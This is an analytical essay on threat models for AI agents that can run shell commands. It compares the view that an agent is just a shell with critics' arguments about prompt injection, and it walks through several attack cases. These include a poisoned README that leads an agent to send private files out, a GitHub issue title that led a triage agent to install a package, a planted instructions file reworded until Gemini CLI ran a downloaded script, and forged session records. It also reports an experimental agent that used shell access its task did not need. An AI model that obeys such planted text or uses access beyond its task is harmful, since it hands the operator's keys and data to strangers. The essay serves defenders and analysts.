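# Threat models for AI agents that can run shell commands

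## How an agent comes to run commands, and what a threat model is

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions such as reading and editing files, searching the web and running programs. Many agents can run any command that the person who installed them could run. Examples include Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people message through WhatsApp or Telegram. Developers of agents and security researchers often disagree about what counts as a security hole. Some developers compare an agent to a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands, and regard running commands as the purpose of the product. Critics answer that only the user types into a terminal, whereas text written by strangers can steer an agent. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a command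 gets from a model to a machine.

### From a request to a running command

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file. Panchekha's *Agent Harnesses are Just Shells* describes the usual setup, in which the model runs on its provider's servers and a second program, the harness, runs on the user's machine and carries out actions. The harness offers the model a set of tools, each a kind of action the model can request. Amp, the agent Panchekha uses, had 22 tools when he wrote, including several for editing and searching files and one called Bash.

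Bash is a shell, a program that reads commands typed in a terminal and starts the other programs they name. For example, `ls` lists the files in a folder, and `git commit` records a change to a project. A developer can also use a shell to install software, publish a release, copy a database or delete every file she owns. A tool that passes text to a shell can therefore do much more than a tool that reads one file.

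Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how Claude Code handles a user's request to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file `auth.ts` contains program code, and the tests are small programs that check whether that code works correctly.

1. The model responds with a request to run `npm test` in the shell, the usual way to start the tests of a JavaScript project. The harness runs the command and sends the output back to the model. Three tests have failed.
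2. The model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and of the file that holds its tests, and the harness returns both.
3. The model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and then a second run of `npm test`. All three tests pass.
4. The model writes a closing message that contains no request for a tool, and the loop ends.

The user wrote one sentence and chose none of the commands. Larger tasks can take dozens of tool calls, and Anthropic's development kit does not limit the number of rounds unless a developer sets a limit.

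The harness checks each request from the model before carrying it out. The operator, the person who installs and configures the agent and on whose authority it acts, can write rules that allow certain commands, such as all those beginning with `npm`, or that block a tool entirely. The permission mode determines how the harness handles requests the rules don't cover. In manual mode, the harness shows the operator an approval prompt before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in what Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls "auto" mode, in which a classifier, rather than the operator, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. If the harness refuses a command, the model receives a rejection message instead of output, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

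The harness checks the text of the request, which may reveal little about what the command will do. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file names, so its effect depends on whoever last edited that file. A harness can inspect a command and its arguments beforehand, but once the command starts a separate process, the harness can no longer see or control what that process does, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*.

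The output returned to the model matters as much for security as the commands it runs. Everything the model has before it in a given round is its context. According to Anthropic, this includes the conversation, file contents, command output, notes saved from earlier sessions, system instructions, and a project file called CLAUDE.md that holds standing instructions. The model's next command depends on all of it, so anyone who can add a line to the test output may be able to influence that command.

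### Whose permissions the command has

An operating system keeps accounts for its users and records which files each account may read or change. Every running program, or process, belongs to an account. When one process starts another, the new process normally gets the same account and a copy of the environment variables, which are named settings that often include passwords for online services. When the operator starts the harness from a terminal, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts `npm`, and `npm` starts the tests, all under the operator's account. The operating system treats a command the same way whether a model or a person chose it. Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

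A working developer's account usually holds private keys that log in to other machines, access tokens for half a dozen services, and an employer's source code, and it has an open connection to the internet. Fixing `auth.ts` required only two files and a test runner. The rest is ambient authority, meaning permission that a program has because of the account it runs under, whether or not the task needs it. The agent keeps all of this authority unless an operator reduces it with a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a program can read, write or contact.

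*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that uses Amazon cloud credentials from its environment to open storage there while working through a repository (a project's folder of code and its history) that a stranger may have written. Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In one scenario the agent needed only its file tools, but it also used the shell in 40% of runs. In another, with secrets in the environment variables, it behaved unsafely in every run. Goel ran each scenario ten times in a set-up meant to bring out the risks, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. They are still evidence against assuming that a model won't use access it doesn't need.

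### Coding agents and chat assistants

Coding agents are one of two kinds of product that come up often in the dispute. They work in a folder of program code on a task the operator has set, often while the operator watches. They include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI (command-line interface), Google's Gemini CLI, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

OpenClaw is the other kind of agent, an assistant that runs on the operator's own machine and takes orders by chat. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. The developer Simon Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's history: Warelay (short for WhatsApp relay) on 24 November, CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Steinberger gave up the Clawd name after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to. Older security reports use the earlier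 names. Willison notes that "claw" has since become a general word for agents that live on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps, and can both follow direct orders and schedule tasks.

According to Krebs on Security (2026), such an assistant is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including the inbox, calendar, programs and chat accounts. That access extends its ambient authority well beyond a folder of code. It also changes who can reach the model, because strangers' text can arrive in messages that anyone may be able to send, rather than just in the files and web pages a coding agent reads.

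### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its rules and approve a refund. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text somewhere the system will pick it up. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

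NVIDIA lists the places where attackers are likely to hide instructions for a coding agent: malicious repositories, pull requests (changes that outsiders propose to a project), a project's change history, standing instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and responses from outside services connected to the agent.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the database a query with blanks in it. The database treats whatever fills the blanks as data, even if it looks like a command. David C argues that models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, roughly the next fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a division between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by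 training a model to give priority to its instructions or by putting markers around outside text. But he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection the way programmers prevented SQL injection. Steinberger likewise called prompt injection unsolved across the industry when he announced OpenClaw's new name.

An attacker may need only a GitHub account to begin, as a case from January 2026 shows. Cline, a coding assistant, used a Claude session to sort incoming bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and any GitHub user could trigger that session by filing a report. On 28 January, someone filed one whose title looked like a performance complaint but contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker still had to exploit several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which then installed OpenClaw on thousands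 of computers without their owners' consent. Krebs on Security describes the case, drawing on an analysis by the security firm grith.ai.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave part of this problem its name in computer security long before language models. It recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in a system folder, so the staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that folder, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for his notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

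By Hardy's account, the code that wrote the notes was correct until the staff added the licence. The compiler then held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program that holds legitimate authority and is tricked by a less privileged party into misusing it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

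An agent that follows a stranger's instruction with the operator's permissions is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, but the agent's case is harder. The compiler wrote its statistics at one point in its code and its debugging notes at another, so a programmer could attach the proper authority to each. A model generates all its requests from one body of text that mixes the operator's words with the stranger's. For this reason, David C calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to focus on limiting what the deputy can do.

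The story also illustrates the term principal, a party whose instructions a system is supposed to obey within stated limits. Tymshare and its customer were both principals of the compiler, though the customer overstepped his limits. When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a test, the developer is its principal, but whoever wrote a file that Claude Code reads along the way is not, even if the file is full of instructions.

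### What a threat model states

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests must be checked because they pass between parties who deserve different degrees of trust. An online shop has one between the customer's browser and its own server. Because the customer controls the browser, the server must look up the price of an item itself and ignore any price the browser sends. With agents, developers have to choose where to draw the boundary. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, for example, draws one around each installation and everyone who is meant to use it.

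A threat model specifies what the defender wants to protect, who might attack it, through which entry points, and under which assumptions. A careful one also lists what it leaves out. The table compares a threat model for an everyday case, a password manager on a laptop, with the one Goel states for agents in the cloud.

| Part | Password manager | Goel's cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| To protect | The stored passwords | Credentials, data and services within the agent's reach |
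| From whom | A thief who has the laptop | An outsider who cannot alter the agent's code or infrastructure but can influence what it reads |
| Entry points | The encrypted file on the disk | Prompts, repository contents, outside data sources |
| Assumptions | The master password is strong | The agent is "benign but fallible"; the machines and services under it work as designed |
| Left out | Malicious software that runs while the passwords are unlocked | New exploit techniques, bugs in underlying systems, poisoned training data, attacks on hardware |

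"Benign but fallible" covers an agent that makes mistakes or falls for a trick, but it excludes one that works against its operator of its own accord. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs a different threat model. A threat model also determines what counts as a vulnerability. Suppose a file in a repository gets an agent to send the operator's keys to a stranger. Under Goel's model this is a central case, but under a model that assumes the operator vouches for everything the agent reads, it is the operator's mistake and the software needs no fix.

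That leaves three questions. The first is whether the comparison with a shell holds. Panchekha drew it to argue for better user interfaces, and a comparison that is good enough for designing an interface may fail for analyzing attacks. The second is how much of the criticism comes from mistaking a deliberate, documented design choice for a defect. The third is what a threat model must contain to cover software that uses one person's authority to act on text that other people wrote.

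## The case that an agent is a shell and its power is intended

Defenders of powerful agents first point out that a harness does much of what a shell does, and that a shell that refused to run commands would be useless.

### What a harness and a shell have in common

Panchekha arrived at the comparison by listing what Amp does for him. Much of his list would also describe Bash:

- It runs commands and shows their output.
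- It starts and stops processes. Amp's model could not yet run a process in the background or pause one, and he wanted both, since shells offer them.
- It lets the user interrupt whatever is running.
- It gives access to files. In a terminal, people edit files with full-screen text programs. Models couldn't operate those when he wrote, so the harness offers editing as a tool of its own.
- It accepts commands from the user directly. In Amp, the `$` key runs a command the user has typed and adds the command and its output to the model's context.

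The remaining parts are a chat channel, a light permissions system, to-do lists and an undo function for edits. Panchekha calls the whole a "collaborative" shell, in which a person and a model work in the same session. He would like to see a version where the person and the model have the same tools, with the person's commands in white and the model's in gold.

He drops that symmetry for permissions, and by default would probably give the human all of them and the model far fewer. He suggests limiting the model to files in the current folder, or having it ask before it does anything dangerous. He is worried about mistakes, so he would offer similar limits to students learning the shell, and might also restrict the human on live servers. He doesn't discuss attackers. The essay is good evidence that a harness does a shell's job, but it gives no reason to grant the model all of its user's permissions.

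### From the resemblance to a security argument

A developer who wants to reject a vulnerability report needs further premises. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A shell runs whatever its authorised user asks it to run.
2. Nobody calls that a vulnerability, because the user already had the power that the command uses.
3. An agent is a shell for its operator, so the commands it runs are the operator's commands.
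4. Therefore a report that an agent ran a command does not describe a vulnerability. The reporter must show that someone crossed a boundary the developers had promised to enforce.

Long practice supports the claims about ordinary shells. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, describes a typical bad security report in Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2026). The reporter had found that an attacker could switch off two security features by changing certain Windows settings. Only an administrator can change those settings, which exist so that administrators can set the security policy. Chen compares the complaint to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside. His test is whether the attacker gains any power he did not already have.

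An older post of his, Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2010), covers people who design an insecure system and then blame one of its parts. In his example, someone complains that a scripting component can overwrite any file on a web server, but an attacker would first have to inject a script that uses the component, and anyone who can do that can already run code. If the same reasoning applies to agents, the fault lies with the operator who let strangers give orders to a program with a shell, since the shell worked as intended.

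Many projects write such exclusions down. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, publish a list of problems they do not treat as security issues. The list excludes tricking a user into running a malicious curl command, because anyone who can do that could have the user run something far worse, such as a command that deletes the whole disk. In *not a security issue*, Nesbitt (2026) describes running AI-assisted scanners over curl's code. One scanner found that a configuration file of 150,000 lines could crash the program. It had read curl's policy and classified the crash as an ordinary bug, because the user would have to run curl with a file or arguments supplied by the attacker.

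Nesbitt calls an exclusion list the threat model restated as concrete cases. The list is useful for sorting reports, but a developer can't use it to answer a critic who thinks the threat model is wrong, because its entries are derived from that model.

The conventional lists also sort inputs by source. According to Nesbitt, Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, trusts the operating system and the developer's own code, but not data arriving from the network or the contents of files it opens for a program. Curl's maintainers reserve their highest severity rating for flaws that let a remote attacker take over a system without any action by the user. So these projects accept that their users have this power, but still take responsibility when a stranger gains it through data. Anyone who cites them in defence of an agent has to show that the agent's commands come from its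 operator.

### Why developers want the power there

Some developers add that an agent without broad power would not be worth having. Mario Zechner's coding agent, pi, has four tools by default: read, write, edit and Bash. It works in "YOLO mode", running every command with the user's permissions and without asking for approval. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) argues that once an agent can write and run code, inspecting its individual commands achieves little, and he calls most of the checks in other agents "security theater". He adds that cutting off the network would stop an agent from sending data out but make it mostly useless, and that people can get around a list of permitted addresses. He writes that everybody already works in YOLO mode to get anything done, so he made it pi's default and only option.

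Willison agrees that asking for approval has drawbacks. The prompts are tedious, and he thinks they greatly reduce an agent's ability to solve a problem by trial and error. But he also calls working without them very dangerous.

Zechner gives no figures for how many people work without prompts. If checks inside the harness are weak, an operator has a reason to put the limits somewhere else, but it does not necessarily follow that an agent should start with the operator's whole account. Zechner himself advises uneasy users to run pi in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine. A summary of his 2026 talk by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, reports his view of the checks in milder terms, saying he does not think repeated confirmations are a sufficient security model for everyone.

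Large companies have given the same reply as independent programmers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, created by Anthropic, for connecting models to outside tools and data. The program that contains the model often starts a tool server on the same machine. Researchers at OX Security reported that user-controlled input could pass straight into the command that starts the server. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. The MCP project's own list of intentional behaviours that are not vulnerabilities includes the fact that a local server may run with the same privileges as the program that started it. By Chen's test, you gain nothing by starting a program that has only your own permissions, but the result is different if someone else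 supplied the command.

### One trust boundary around each OpenClaw installation

OpenClaw's maintainers have worked out this position in more detail than most. Each installation is built around a process called the Gateway, which checks who is calling, passes messages to the right agent and applies the rules about tools. The Gateway can also run commands on other devices, called nodes, once they are paired with it.

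The maintainers of OpenClaw draw one trust boundary around each Gateway and expect it to contain a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. They treat anyone who logs in to the Gateway or can change its configuration files as a trusted operator. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares that agent's authority. Teams can give members roles that limit what their connections may do, but the maintainers describe these roles as guardrails for people who cooperate, and do not promise that they will stop a hostile colleague. People who don't trust one another need separate Gateways, preferably under separate accounts or on separate machines.

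This choice has large consequences inside the boundary. By default, an agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the same Gateway, including transcripts of other users' conversations. Operators can narrow this access. The default suits some groups whose members trust one another, but it would be alarming where strangers share a Gateway.

By the same reasoning, an agent may run commands on the Gateway's machine, or on a paired node, without asking anyone. The maintainers call this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes stricter settings, which can block all such commands, allow only listed ones, or prompt a person before each one. OpenClaw blocks commands by default when the operator has assigned them to a sandbox. The maintainers say that prompts reduce the risk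 of accidents but do not separate one user from another.

Controls on who can reach the agent are much tighter. Under the defaults set out in OpenClaw's *Security*, a Gateway on an ordinary machine accepts connections only from that machine. On most chat services, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent does not process the message. The agent takes part only in group chats the operator has listed, and usually responds there only when someone mentions it by name. Documented exceptions include the container version, which accepts outside connections by default, and a few workplace chat services, which let in every member of the workspace.

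### Identity first, scope next, model last

The maintainers sum up their approach as an order of work for the operator:

1. **Identity:** decide who may talk to the agent.
2. **Scope:** decide where it may act, using tool rules, device permissions, sandboxes and limits on group chats.
3. **Model:** assume that someone can manipulate the model, and arrange things so that little damage follows.

The order makes sense for an assistant that takes instructions by chat. In the maintainers' experience, most failures happen because someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked, without any clever exploit. Ordinary code can check a sender's identity against a list, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the message is. A rule that removes the shell tool works equally well however sophisticated the attack is. The maintainers put the model's judgment last because it is the least dependable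 of the three.

The defaults follow this order only in part. They enforce identity from the first day but leave the operator to set much of the scope, since an unsandboxed agent can run any command its account allows. An earlier version of OpenClaw's security guide offered a ready-made stricter configuration that blocks commands and file tools, and advised operators to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later. An operator who accepts the product's defaults starts with close to the widest access. The maintainers consider this reasonable for one person with a personal assistant. Their reasoning assumes that person has decided what the agent may reach, but many people never change a default.

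### Four rows of the boundary table

To help sort incoming reports, the maintainers publish a table that pairs each control with a "common misread". Four rows illustrate their reasoning.

| Control | Its purpose, according to OpenClaw | The misreading |
|---|---|---|
| `sessionKey` | Selects the conversation a message belongs to | "Session key is a user auth boundary" |
| The `!` shell in the local terminal interface | Runs a command the operator explicitly asks for | "Local shell convenience command is remote injection" |
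| Node pairing and node commands | Lets an operator run commands on paired devices | "Remote device control should be treated as untrusted user access by default" |
| Prompt and content guardrails | Reduce the risk of abuse of the model | "Prompt injection alone proves auth bypass" |

In OpenClaw, a `sessionKey` identifies a conversation and is not meant to restrict access to it. A logged-in user can therefore open someone else's conversation by supplying a different key. That would be a serious flaw on a public website, but OpenClaw's maintainers trust everyone who has logged in to a Gateway with every conversation on it. Their position is sound as long as those users do trust one another.

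The comparison with a terminal fits the `!` shell best, and the `!` shell closely resembles the `$` key that Panchekha likes in Amp. The operator, at her own machine, asks for a command and it runs. Nobody else is involved, and it is hard to see what a fix would be.

Node commands look more alarming because one machine is running code on another. The earlier guide described running a command on a paired Mac as "remote code execution on the Mac". Administrators do the same thing daily with SSH, the standard program for logging in to a distant computer. Security depends on who can pair a device, so the maintainers treat pairing as the boundary and the commands that follow as the operator's own. By their reasoning, a way to pair a device without permission would be a vulnerability.

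In the row on guardrails, the maintainers are right that tricking a model with a hidden instruction does not, on its own, prove that the login failed. Someone who does this has not logged in to the Gateway and holds no password or token for it. Whether the trick is another kind of vulnerability is a separate dispute. The instruction can also come from someone nobody trusts, whereas in the other three rows a person whom OpenClaw trusts asks for the action.

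### Reports the maintainers close without action

The maintainers apply the same reasoning to a list of findings they usually close. It includes claims that assume hostile users on one Gateway, complaints that an operator can read session histories, and attacks that consist only of prompt injection and bypass no rule, login or sandbox. Some entries have nothing to do with agents, such as reports of missing web protections on Gateways that only the local machine can reach, and of faults in Discord code that the project does not contain.

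An entry on device pairing is the best example of this reasoning. OpenClaw can approve a new device automatically, and reporters have objected that this feature is on by default. The Gateway first logs in to the device over SSH and reads its identity key, then approves the device only if that key exactly matches the one in the request. The check can therefore succeed only if the key is already in the operator's own account on a machine the operator controls. An attacker who could put it there would already be inside, as in Chen's example of the door.

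Steinberger explains the purpose of the written policy in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's site. The project was receiving far more security reports than its process could handle, and its maintainers closed more of them as invalid than they published. He quotes one type of false report as "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run code on someone else's machine). Steinberger wanted "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", meaning a way to tell a crossed boundary from the product's normal behaviour. He also lists real flaws that the project has fixed, including authentication faults, sandbox escapes and mistakes in the approval process. Defenders of the position that an agent's power is intended can therefore use it to separate valid reports from invalid ones, and they do.

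If a vulnerability is a breach of a promised boundary, developers can choose which boundaries to promise, and a developer who promised none would have no vulnerabilities. Nesbitt's advice on documentation helps a little by holding developers to the promises they have made. If a program behaves differently from its manual, he would call that a security issue only where the manual described a security guarantee that somebody relied on. His advice cannot show whether the developers should have promised more.

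### What the position concedes

Defenders of this view don't claim that the model is reliable. OpenClaw's maintainers tell operators to assume that people can manipulate the model. The earlier guide calls instructions to the model "soft guidance only" and says firm enforcement has to come from tool rules, approvals, sandboxes and lists of permitted senders. GitHub's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an advisory about an agent's power to change its own settings, states that the model is "not a trusted principal" under OpenClaw's security model.

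The maintainers also accept in the earlier guide that checking senders is not enough, because hostile instructions can arrive in the material the agent reads even if only the owner can message it. They suggest having a second agent without dangerous tools read such material and pass on a summary. Zechner admits the same about pi, which has no search tool by default but can still download pages with curl and read files from disk.

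### Whether the operator is the author of the command

These admissions cast doubt on one premise, that the commands an agent runs are its operator's commands. The rest of the argument mostly holds. Shells do run what their users ask, and security teams have good reasons to reject reports about power the user already had, but neither point helps a developer if the command came from somebody else.

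Taken literally, the premise is false, because the user who asked Claude Code to fix the tests in `auth.ts` never typed `npm test`. A defender can answer that she delegated the choice of commands, as people do when they hire an accountant, and that a command is hers if it serves the task she set. That defense covers `npm test`, but not a command that sends her keys to a stranger because a file contained an instruction to do so.

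To cover that case too, a defender of this view must also claim that the operator is responsible for whatever the agent runs, because the operator installed it and knew or should have known that text can steer it. That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't depend on the agent's likeness to a shell, since the same argument could apply to any dangerous product with a clear warning on the box.

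A better reply is that people already use ordinary shells to run code and display text from strangers. A developer who types `npm test` in a newly downloaded project runs its author's script. Curl's maintainers do not count it as a flaw when text from a server contains codes that change what the user sees in the terminal. They advise users to save such files and view them more safely. The defender can argue that if people accept these risks in a terminal, an agent that reads a stranger's file adds no new kind of risk.

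Whether this view is right depends on how much an outsider's text can change the commands an agent runs. One could test this by giving an agent the same operator request twice, changing only a file or message that an outsider wrote, and comparing the commands.

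## The case that the shell comparison misleads

Most critics of the comparison accept that a harness does a shell's job, but they object to the conclusions developers draw from it. In *Why giving your coding agent shell access is a bad idea*, Gasperowicz (2026) writes that "It's just a terminal" works for human users for reasons that don't carry over to agents. Unlike an agent, a person types slowly, looks at a command before pressing Enter, has colleagues who may notice a mistake, and wants to keep her job.

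Pelaseyed (2026) argues in *The Threat Model for Coding Agents is Backwards* that the user of a coding agent gains nothing by tricking it, because she already has every permission it has. She is therefore the likely victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the repository, web page or package the agent reads. This argument accepts Raymond Chen's test of whether an attacker gains any power he did not already have, but applies it to that outsider, who may gain all of the user's permissions through the agent.

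Meller (2026), in *From magic to malware*, adds that with agents "the line between reading instructions and executing them collapses". All three write for companies with something to sell, but academic researchers describe the same mechanism. OpenClaw's maintainers also accept part of the point, listing prompt injection on their security programme's page among the risks "that traditional software doesn't have".

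### One README, read twice

Suppose a project's README, the file that explains how to set it up, contains the line "To sync updates, run `scripts/sync.sh`," and the script sends private files to a stranger's server. The example is adapted from *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026). A developer can print the file in her terminal with `cat README.md`. Her agent may read the same file while fixing a bug, to find out how to start the tests.

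| Step | The developer prints the file | The agent reads the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She types `cat README.md`, and the shell interprets that one line. | She types "Fix the date bug", and the harness puts her request in the model's context. |
| 2 | The shell starts `cat`, which copies the file's characters to the terminal. | The model requests the README, and the harness opens it. |
| 3 | The terminal draws the characters. The shell never receives them. | The harness adds the characters to the context, after her request. |
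| 4 | The shell waits for her to type another line. | The harness sends the whole context to the model, which computes its next request from all of it. |
| 5 | The script runs only if she decides to run it. | If the model requests `scripts/sync.sh` and no rule stops it, the harness runs it under her account. |

The two cases differ at the third step. In the terminal, the README's text appears on a screen that the shell does not read. In the agent, the model receives that text along with the developer's request and generates the next command from both. Some harnesses put markers around outside text, as OpenClaw does with fetched pages and attachments, but the model still receives the markers and the text as one input.

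The planted line influences the next command but doesn't determine it. The model may ignore the line or warn the developer, and how often it does so depends heavily on the model and the attack. Kao and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into 500 real READMEs, and their main test agent, which ran the now-old Claude Sonnet 3.7, often obeyed them. They counted an attack as successful only if the private file reached an outside server, and an ordinary README would give an agent no reason to send it there. The agent also followed links, and instructions one link away worked better than those in the README itself.

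Printing a file can also be unsafe. Terminals treat some character sequences as controls, such as those that change the colour of text. Nguyen (2026), in *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2*, describes a file that could run a program when someone printed it in iTerm2, a terminal emulator. One of iTerm2's features exchanges messages with a helper script on a remote machine, and the helper's replies arrive as ordinary terminal output. The malicious file contained forged replies, which iTerm2 accepted. It then sent its next messages, which the local shell received as typed input. Part of one message matched the name of a program that the attacker had placed in the same folder, so the shell ran it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72913* describes a similar flaw in Kitty, another terminal.

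These cases weaken any claim that text in a terminal is always inert, but they also show that terminal maintainers treat such behaviour as a bug to fix. Nguyen's team reported the iTerm2 problem on 30 March 2026, and a fix was in the source code the next day. According to the public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026), the terminal accepted messages that did not come from a legitimate helper. A developer can fix that by making the terminal reject such messages. An agent, however, has to let what it reads affect what it does next, or it could not respond to a failed test.

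### Who composes the command

The shell comparison has two roles, the shell and the person typing into it. Panchekha treats the harness as the shell and has both the user and the model type into it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenClaw-style agents with a whole operating system. There, the harness corresponds to the kernel, the core of the system that controls access to everything else. The model also takes the user's place, as an untrusted user who sends the kernel requests.

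A harness can work well as a shell and still take its commands from a model that strangers can fool. Much of the disagreement arises because defenders of the comparison are usually describing the harness, while critics are describing the model. The comparison is exact when a user types a command with Amp's `$` key, because she wrote the command herself. When the model requests a command, she has at most delegated the choice.

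### Whether data can become instructions

Shells, too, sometimes treat data as instructions. A carelessly written script can run part of a file name as a command, and programmers prevent this by quoting the name, which makes the shell take it literally. Operating systems also keep programs separate. As Pirch and colleagues point out, the programs in a single Bash script cannot read one another's memory. They exchange results only through explicit channels such as pipes and temporary files.

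An agent's tools all write their results into the same context, so a web page fetched earlier can affect the arguments of a later shell command, even if nobody meant to connect the two. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation to prevent this in any of the four agents they studied, including OpenClaw. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default*.

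Agents are designed to treat some text in a repository as instructions. *Weaponizing AI Assistants* (2025), a blog post by a security practitioner, describes planting a file of standing instructions in a project. The agent reads this file when someone opens the project and asks it a question. The practitioner used the file to instruct Google's Gemini CLI to download and run a script. The first wording failed, so the practitioner asked Gemini to improve it. The new version presented the commands as setup that the agent had to complete before it could see all the project's files. By contrast, moving into a folder in Bash does not normally run anything in it.

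### Whether the same input gives the same action

A simple shell script does the same thing every time if nothing else on the machine changes, and a reviewer can predict its behavior by reading it. OpenClaw users extend their agents with skills, which look a little like scripts. A skill describes how to reach a goal, and the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. Pirch and colleagues call it a common misconception that a skill sets out a precise workflow. Goel's agent also varied, using the shell in some runs of a scenario and not in others.

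This variation is not a vulnerability in itself, and it hinders attackers, who can't count on a planted sentence working. But it also makes the defender's checks less informative, because an agent that handles a README safely today may not do so tomorrow with a longer conversation in its context. A reviewer can read a skill's instructions but can't be sure which commands the agent will run in response.

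### Memory that outlasts the session

Bash keeps a list of the commands a person has typed, but it doesn't run them again by itself. It does run a settings file called `.bashrc` whenever it starts an interactive session, so an attacker who can change that file can gain lasting control.

An attacker may not need write access to any file to influence an agent's memory. Agents save notes and summaries of long conversations, and Pirch and colleagues warn that planted text can survive in them. Trend Micro, a security company, treats this persistence as a fourth source of risk, alongside access to files and commands, exposure to untrusted text, and the ability to send data out. The company describes how an agent could read an instruction and act on it weeks later, but does not cite a case where this happened.

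Li and colleagues tested another route, forging entries in the session records that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI save so that users can resume them. All three loaded a forged entry as a message from the user. An attacker who can edit those records can often edit `.bashrc` too, in which case, by Chen's test, the forgery gives him little he didn't already have. Notes that the agent writes itself are more worrying, since a stranger might get text into them just by having the agent read it.

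### Speed and unattended running

Gasperowicz gives the example of an agent that mixes up two cloud accounts and runs a command on the live system instead of the test system. He also imagines one that repeats a wrong action two hundred times before anyone notices. He exaggerates when he says the loop takes milliseconds, because the model has to generate a request before each command. But even if an agent ran one command every few seconds, most people would struggle to check them all. MITRE (2026), a research organisation, studied attacks on OpenClaw and warns that attackers can turn an agent's features into a complete takeover "in seconds".

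Speed is the weakest of the differences, since administrators have run scripts overnight for decades and a bad script can delete files faster than any agent. But somebody can read a script before it runs, whereas an agent working overnight chooses its commands as it goes, so nobody can review them all in advance. This matters even without an attacker, because the agent's own mistakes can pile up before the operator looks.

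### Who can reach the tool

A shell takes commands from whoever is at the keyboard or has logged in. An agent connected to a chat app can receive messages from many more people. In Trend Micro's "Good Morning" attack scenario, a WhatsApp message from an unknown number offers a recipe. Hidden text instructs the model to package the operator's SSH keys and send them to the attacker.

OpenClaw's default pairing step stops this attack at the start. The attack can work only if the operator lets unknown senders in and the model then follows their instructions.

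Operators sometimes let more people message an agent. OpenClaw's documentation warns about Slack workspaces where everyone can message the bot, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools*. Any permitted sender can get the agent to use its browser, files or shell within the operator's limits, so colleagues with no account on the machine can cause commands to run there.

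Email exposes the agent to even more people. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that an agent processing Gmail handles each message in a separate conversation but keeps its tools and file access. Unless the operator restricts that agent, anyone who knows the email address may be able to put text in front of a model that can run commands. Blocking every outside message would not solve the README problem.

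### Do people already run strangers' scripts?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that shells run untrusted code every day. Many projects offer an installation command that downloads a script with curl and pipes it into Bash, so it runs without the user reading it first. An npm package can include scripts that run during installation. The `make` program runs the commands in a project's makefile, whoever wrote them.

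One of Pelaseyed's own examples supports this reply. In it, a malicious project runs an "asset validation" script during installation. The script extracts and runs code hidden in a logo file, which sends the user's environment variables, including any access keys, to the attacker. A person who typed `npm install` in the project would expose the same keys. Auth0, a company that sells login software, says that when an agent runs an install command from a README, "you've basically executed someone else's script with your permissions", which is also true when a person runs the command.

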